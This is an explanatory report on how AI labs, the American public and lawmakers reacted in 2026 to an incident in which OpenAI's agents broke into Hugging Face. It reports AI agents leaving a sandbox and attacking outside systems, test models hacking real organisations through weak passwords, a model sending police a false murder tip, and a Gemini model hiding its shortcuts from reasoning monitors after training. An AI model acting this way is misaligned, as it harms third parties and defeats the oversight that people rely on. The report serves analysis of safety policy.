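In February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The commitment had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. According to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company faced competitive pressure and needed flexibility to remain viable. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* took this to mean that Anthropic would rather race than delay a risky model.

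In a blog post of 4 June, "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered both positions.

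Before any model had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic had publicly refused to stop on its own but offered to stop alongside others. Its main reason was that AI was taking over the work of building AI. Any account of how the break-in affected the rest of the industry has to take this earlier position as its starting point.

### Other labs check their own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. It found three runs in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the models had internet access even though their instructions described a simulation without it. The models treated the organisations' computers as part of the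 exercise and got in through weak passwords and unprotected services. Anthropic found no sign of lasting harm or stolen data.

Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. These cases would probably have stayed unknown without the break-in at Hugging Face, so Anthropic's review is one of the clearest effects the break-in had outside OpenAI. Gene therapy researchers likewise sent the NIH hundreds of overdue reports only after Jesse Gelsinger's death.

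Anthropic suspended every hacking test that might reach the public internet and started a wider review of its procedures. The suspension was much narrower than OpenAI's, which halted most research in which its frontier models could run code. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

Anthropic also rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation to see whether newer models would repeat it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than the model in the original incident, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the result is a poor guide to how they would behave on a real network.

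Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third in recent weeks. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quoted a Meta statement describing the failure as "similar to previously reported instances with other companies". The comparison was convenient for Meta, because a lab risks less by admitting to something its rivals have already admitted. OpenAI's candour may therefore have made the later disclosures easier.

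Google described a different kind of failure on 13 October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. There is no sign that the break-in prompted Google to publish this. The failure matters for OpenAI's remedy because monitors that read a model's reasoning are much less useful if the model has learned to leave things out.

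### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

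The AI workers were not yet asking any lab to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later, with an outside party checking that everyone complied.

The statement does not mention the break-in. It argues that labs may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic had made all of these points in June. OpenAI also focuses on acceleration in its supporting statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and says pacing will be needed "at some point in the future".

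Still, the break-in probably helped the letter. Nolan links the two and describes widespread alarm inside the labs. Sam Altman, whose company had helped word the letter, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident most likely determined when the letter came out and led many people to sign it, though the request itself was older. This fits Kingdon's view that disasters help people who already have a proposal ready, though here those people were inside the industry.

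### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 9 September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

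Coxon called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Those systems do not exist yet, and a person could worry about them without knowing about the Hugging Face incident.

Three days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) did cite the break-in as one of two developments that had convinced Amodei that labs must improve their models more slowly. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

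Amodei argued that the agents in the break-in did little damage because their abilities were limited. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That timing is a judgement, and it depends on his first concern, since the danger is near only if abilities are growing fast. He also urged every frontier lab to "act as if OAI-HF [the break-in] had happened to them".

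He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean continuing to train models, but slowly enough that labs have time to align and secure each one and evaluators have time to confirm that they have done so. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for signs of deception, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

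Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's appeal on the day he published it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated warnings he had given for years (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported the call. Later that month, OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing.

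On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to the labs' staff. Amodei believes nearly the opposite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He said those companies then became much more interested in the practice. The events at OpenAI partly support both views. The two employees who reportedly warned about weak monitoring could do so only because they worked there, but the executives went ahead with the tests anyway.

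Amodei's essay is thus the best evidence that the break-in changed a rival's thinking, though faster progress also contributed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he wrote in June, describes political institutions as slow to respond, and his company had already asked for the option to pause. By September he had gone from saying that labs might someday need to slow down to saying that they must. The break-in and the faster progress both happened between June and September.

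### What the labs did that autumn

New models kept arriving after the appeals. The table gives some of the main ones, and it is not complete.

| Date (2026) | Company | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon (safety account on the 13th) |
| By 9 November | Meta | Muse Ember |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
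| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

These updates were substantial. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete as well as a professional would, the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic published that result eight weeks after its chief executive called for slower progress.

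Spending also continued. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company made an operating loss of $567 million between July and September, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A lab that planned to use less computing power would be unlikely to pay extra to get it quickly, although some of that computing power must have gone to serving customers rather than training. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year.

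NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported, on the day of Amodei's essay, that OpenAI had decided to delay its stock market listing. Anthropic continued with its plans to list and filed an amended prospectus on 10 November.

The most direct evidence about pace comes from METR, the nonprofit that had sent staff to investigate the break-in. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help others speed up.

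OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. On 22 November it published the record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model that has only been pretrained predicts text it has not seen (here, OpenAI's own code). A lower loss means a better model. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

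Google DeepMind is a partial exception. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, but at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that using AI to help build the next models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

### What these measures miss

None of this evidence can rule out a modest slowdown. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, nine months before the break-in. If Anthropic would have improved at 2.4 times the old rate, but extra caution after July reduced this to 2 times, its progress would be a sixth slower than it would have been. Outsiders would still see that the rate of progress had doubled and conclude that nobody had slowed down.

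The pretraining figures have a similar problem, because the acceleration began months before the break-in. They would also barely reflect OpenAI's first pause, which applied to reinforcement learning and not to pretraining. A lab can also lower its loss quickly and then hold the model back for safety checks.

Release dates reflect decisions made months earlier, and spending reflects even older ones, because companies order chips and data centres long in advance. Bills due in October are therefore weak evidence of what executives thought in September. If executives changed their minds that autumn, the effect might not appear in purchases until 2027.

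The measures do rule out a larger slowdown. If the labs had slowed to their pre-2026 rate of progress, METR would not have found these speeds at Anthropic in October. Any effect the break-in had on the rest of the industry was small compared with the acceleration already under way.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, one change that outsiders can check. This doesn't slow training, but it could let someone outside the company compare planned training runs with actual ones, a comparison that is missing here.

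### Why a lab would ask for a slowdown and not start one

Critics see a contradiction in the companies' position, and some see marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that the companies wanted to look like cautious market leaders when they needed to raise money. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction also distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

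But one would expect even a lab with sincerely frightened leaders to refuse to slow down alone. Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Two labs each choose whether to slow down. Each lab that keeps going adds to a shared danger, which lowers each lab's score by 2 points. A lab that keeps going while its rival slows down also takes 3 points' worth of business from it. Lab A's result is listed first.

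| | Lab B slows down | Lab B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| **Lab A keeps going** | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B slows down, A does better by keeping going (+1 instead of 0). If B keeps going, A still does better by keeping going (−4 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both keep going and end up with −4, although both would get 0 if they slowed down together.

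Now suppose an incident convinces both labs that the danger is worse, and each lab's work does 2.5 points of harm instead of 2. A joint slowdown is now worth 5 points to each lab rather than 4, so their leaders have more reason to ask for one. But each lab is still better off continuing, whatever the other does, unless the harm rises above 3 points, the value of the business at stake. An incident can therefore lead to much louder, sincere appeals for a slowdown and hardly any change in behaviour.

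A rule that binds both labs would get them to slow down even when they aren't afraid enough to do so on their own. In the original table, a penalty of just over 1 point for continuing would be enough. This is why a worried executive might lobby for regulation of his own company. A self-interested executive might want the same rules, so wanting them doesn't show which motive he has.

The example leaves out that real labs can slow down a little, or for a fortnight, as OpenAI did when the danger came from its own systems and the downsides of continuing had become unusually visible. It also leaves out that labs disagree about how large the danger is and start from different positions. A slowdown that kept every lab in its current position would benefit the leader, which by most accounts was Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's more detailed November proposals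 "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. OpenAI had a different interest in a joint slowdown, because it had already lost some weeks of training and its rivals had not.

Critics underestimate the case for sincerity in one respect. When Amodei wrote in September that AI was speeding up AI research, outsiders had to take his word for it, but METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and largely agreed. Someone can also be both afraid and commercially motivated, so evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other. A better test of sincerity is what a lab gives up before its rivals are bound to do the same. Anthropic had offered access and OpenAI some weeks of training, but neither had given up its place near the front. In November, Amodei still thought that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states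 might then build powerful AI first.

A joint slowdown faces some practical obstacles. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wanted government support. Cheating would also be easy. Anthropic had warned in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead (Quartz, 2026). Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this, but evaluators at Anthropic can't tell whether OpenAI or a Chinese lab has stopped.

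## What the public thought before and after

Voters and customers could force labs to slow down even if no lab will go first. Most Americans were already uneasy about AI before July 2026, and the best comparison of opinion before and after the break-in at Hugging Face showed no increase in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Fear that AI will end humanity probably did rise by September, mainly among liberals, but by then the public had also heard the heads of AI companies call for a slowdown.

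### Opinion before the break-in

Three surveys came out in the month after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Two were conducted before it, and the third almost certainly was too. Pew Research Center (2026) reported on 18 August that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but it questioned them on 22–28 June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 10 August, but its interviews ended on 19 July. The third survey, by Bentley University and Gallup, was covered by Semafor on 29 July. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives no interview dates, but eight days would be a very short time to question people, weight their answers and write them up.

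Pew has asked people every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. That rise, the largest change in the series, came as ChatGPT spread rather than after an accident.

Opinion of AI worsened in two other survey series in the year before the break-in. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Young adults' views changed most in Gallup's survey, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows an eight-point rise in concern among people under 30 in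 the year to June.

Different answer options may explain why Pew's figure stayed flat while Quinnipiac's rose. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Quinnipiac's respondents must choose between harm and good or decline to answer. Between its two surveys, "more harm" rose 11 points, while "more good" fell 4 and the share with no opinion fell 7. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

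The table adds a question from YouGov (2026) about whether people are concerned that AI will end the human race.

| Question | Before 21 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | – |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | – |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
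| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024), 45% (spring 2026) | By ideology only |

Only Quinnipiac's row has national figures from both before and after the break-in. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys cover a single moment.

### What Quinnipiac's comparison can detect

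In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good. Quinnipiac called this little changed from 55% in March.

The March poll questioned 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. The margin for a change between two polls is larger because chance affects both. If the September poll also had a margin of 3.3 points, the margin for the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.7. So the break-in and everything else that happened between March and September probably didn't add more than about three points, but the polls could have missed a small increase. The previous year's 11-point rise is well outside the margin.

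If the share had kept rising by a point a month, as it did between April 2025 and March 2026, it would have reached about 61% in September. A rise that draws on undecided people has to slow as fewer of them remain, so the shortfall doesn't show that the break-in reassured the public. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found that 80% of Americans were already very or somewhat concerned about AI. Something similar may have happened with driverless cars, where most people were already frightened and the Cruise accident made no visible difference to public opinion.

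A question about daily life is also a poor way to detect a reaction to this incident. The agents attacked a company that most people had never heard of, and the attack did not change anyone's daily life. Someone could find the story terrifying and still expect AI to help with everyday tasks.

### Fear of extinction

YouGov's question about the end of the human race suits the purpose better. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov then changed the order and wording of its questions, in case the earlier ones had alarmed people, and got much the same result. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov 2023) and 36% in a late 2024 YouGov survey cited by MarketingProfs. Concern rose again during 2025 (YouGov 2025) and reached 45% in the survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026. It was thus close to its April 2023 level more than three months before OpenAI's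 agents attacked Hugging Face.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was 44%, almost unchanged. This is the clearest sign of a change in opinion on an identical question, but because the earlier poll was in 2023, some of the increase among liberals may have come before July.

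A 19-point rise among liberals would also look much smaller in a national figure. If liberals are a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their minds, it would add about five points. Two YouGov surveys of about 1,100 people each, with margins of error of 3.8 points, can differ by that much by chance.

Another YouGov survey, run with *The Economist* on 18–21 September, had similar results. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a general increase in concern, but the parties again differed. 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

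These surveys came eight weeks or more after OpenAI's disclosure, but only days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Pollsters presented their work as a response to those later events. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a series of warnings that week, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) mentions warnings from industry figures. But Amodei had cited the break-in as a reason for his alarm, so the break-in may have influenced the public mainly by frightening people whom journalists quote.

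### Why the autumn polls don't make a trend

Different pollsters' results are hard to compare, because a difference of a few points could easily come from the wording, the answers on offer or the way each pollster recruits people. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported an *Economist*/YouGov poll in which over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The lower October figure doesn't on its own show that people became calmer after AI agents attacked a company.

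The figures on human survival are even less consistent. In YouGov's spring survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In early June, 27% of voters told the magazine *The Argument* that extinction because of AI was likely. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The questions differed, so putting these figures on one graph would misleadingly show fear falling by 40% in two months and then nearly tripling.

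Several differences in the questions can produce gaps of this size:

- People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as most homeowners are about fire.
- "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of", so more people can agree with it.
- YouGov shows people a "not sure" option on a screen, and 18% chose it in the spring. Quinnipiac's interviewers talk to people by phone, and only about 2% gave no answer.
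- Naming AI may itself matter. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should logically be at least as high as the one for AI, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

Even YouGov's question is ambiguous, as a contributor to the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out. A person may answer "very concerned" because they expect extinction, or because they think it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. The ambiguity matters less when YouGov compares its own results over time, since they all share it.

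Two news outlets used different terms for what was probably the same poll. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", while The Express Tribune wrote that about two thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk".

### Slower, but not stopped

Some polls can't measure a change in opinion but still show what people wanted in the autumn, and their results largely agree. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. This 30% took a stricter position than Amodei, who opposes a general pause.

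In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The answer is more informative than most because the question included a drawback. But most people would not notice any loss from slower development, and Downs expected enthusiasm to fade only once people saw who would have to give something up. Quinnipiac did not ask how many would accept more expensive products or China taking the lead in AI.

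Most of the public also wanted more AI regulation before the break-in. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more, including 48% who wanted much more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share who said the government had done too little was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, a difference that could be due to chance.

The break-in also did not persuade most people that AI acting by itself is the main danger. In September, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Even after an incident in which agents chose their own target, many people seem to have thought mostly about criminals and hostile governments. Distrust of the companies may be part of the reason. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, whose warnings were widely reported that month.

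### Whether voters care enough

Before the break-in, AI had very low salience, meaning that people gave the issue very little attention. When *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

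A quarter of all voters expected extinction but ranked two other issues above AI. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top, so most of the 6% who ranked it there must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or electricity bills. The title is a little unfair, though, because a voter may care about extinction but see no candidate who could prevent it, or may think it so distant that rent comes first.

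The best way to see whether the break-in changed this would be to ask the same voters to rank the same issues again. The number of polls about AI in September shows that editors and pollsters had become more interested, but unlike most voters, they follow the news for a living.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to pay attention to public opinion on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, found that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. This is weak evidence that AI would decide many votes, because some respondents might never have raised the issue if the poll hadn't asked about it. Democrats led the same poll by 12 points and were ahead on several other issues, so it can't show how much AI contributed to their lead.

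The parties' positions on AI were also unclear to many voters. Quinnipiac's analyst said independents were siding with Democrats on AI, among other subjects, but the AP-NORC poll found few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling it. Both may be right if independents picked the party they already preferred. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. That gap could make it harder to turn the broad support for rules into a bipartisan law.

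According to Fortune, data centres had become a prominent issue in major election races. People mostly opposed them because of their local effects. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Candidates could have campaigned on these complaints even if no AI attack had occurred.

### How an experiment could help

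An experiment could separate the effect of the break-in from the effect of other news. Researchers would give a random half of their participants a short account of the incident and the other half an unrelated article, then ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would be due to the account. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the break-in.

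*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), is probably the closest precedent, though it is about headlines rather than an incident. In three experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This fits the autumn polls, in which more people feared misuse than autonomous agents. However, experiments like these measure opinion minutes after people read something, and the effect might be gone in a week.

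The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned the same 1,241 people twice, in early spring and in the weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A useful alternative would be to interview them a third time, which could show who had changed their minds and whether they were the people who had heard about the break-in. It still couldn't separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings that followed.

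### Whether dislike of AI costs the labs anything

So far, Americans have grown to dislike AI more while also using it more. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac's "more harm" figure rose by 11 points, and the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%.

The Annenberg survey's results are less favorable to the labs. The share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Both changes are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. School holidays may explain part of them, since almost daily use fell from 25% to 14% among people under 30, but holidays can't explain why the share who had not used AI rose from 25% to 34% among people over 65. The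 break-in didn't cause these changes, because the public did not yet know it was OpenAI's doing.

In the summer wave, 54% of people who don't use AI expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. Some non-users may avoid AI because they dislike it, while others may dislike it because they have never found it useful. The labs lose sales to public opinion only among the first group.

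There is no sign that customers punished OpenAI for the break-in. In September, OpenAI was turning away some new subscribers because it lacked computing power. Businesses also buy a lot of AI, and an employee who distrusts ChatGPT may have to use it anyway.

Public dislike of AI can affect the labs more directly through data centres, because a community can block a building without a national law. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves of the Annenberg survey. Among people interviewed both times, it rose by 12.5 points, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the increase. But the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed over the same months.

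A record number of data centres were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures reported by Axios. Morgan Stanley analysts described public opposition as "a binding constraint", particularly on data centres. A lab with fewer chips must train smaller models, train them more slowly or serve fewer customers, so enough cancellations would change its course. But a developer can often find another site, in which case the lab gets the computing power months later.

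## How governments responded in 2026

In September 2026 most Americans told pollsters they wanted stricter rules for AI, but in early December the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models. California and the European Union had binding rules, but these were written with other failures in mind and applied poorly to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What labs had to report

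California's SB 53 was in force in July, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is questionable because the law's text excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to make models hack. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that would have been awkward because the company called the episode a warning shot for the world.

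Any report would have gone to the governor's emergency office, not to the public. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, which may or may not have included that office.

Another part of SB 53 does cover models that a lab uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, according to the text of the law reproduced by the law firm Sidley, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's mentioned the agents that had been getting online since May. Developers that break the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, O'Melveny. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company big enough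 to count as a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act could not apply because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a model acting on its own initiative as an incident, if this gave evidence of a greater risk of serious harm, and the break-in fits that description fairly well. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

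The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but the break-in also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in. Regulators appear to have taken no public action under the Act over the incident.

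All of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or has reason to suspect it, so they can start late if the company is slow to notice. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A 15-day deadline would have done little to shorten that delay, since most of it passed before Anthropic knew. A duty to monitor models during training and testing would have helped more.

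On 22 August, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), which points out that OpenAI had opposed the law a year earlier. The request is one of the clearest political effects of the break-in, because OpenAI cited the break-in as its reason. But the legislature had only nine days to act before its session ended on 31 August.

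### Congress runs out of time

Before the break-in, the federal government's position was set out in an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals largely with cybersecurity. Of the tasks listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the first ones due concern protecting the government's own systems. The order also asks labs to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had said 90 days.

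In a letter on 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that would not slow down, and OpenAI announced its slowdown eight days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raised the question of how much the threat had influenced the company. OpenAI never said when the slowdown began, so nobody outside the company can rule out an effect. But OpenAI had announced tighter research controls on 21 July and a slower release of Astra on 7 August, both before the letter. Sanders sits with the minority party, so he could not have scheduled a vote. His letter might have affected when OpenAI publicised its slowdown.

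Congress became much more active in September. Three influential senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a safety bill that they might introduce within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, rather than the break-in, had largely prompted the bill, though the recent hacking incidents had raised concern in Congress more generally.

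The senators' draft would have let the government block unsafe models and placed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. Companies want a single national standard, but a weak one could protect the public less than California's law does. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, opposed overriding state laws on those terms.

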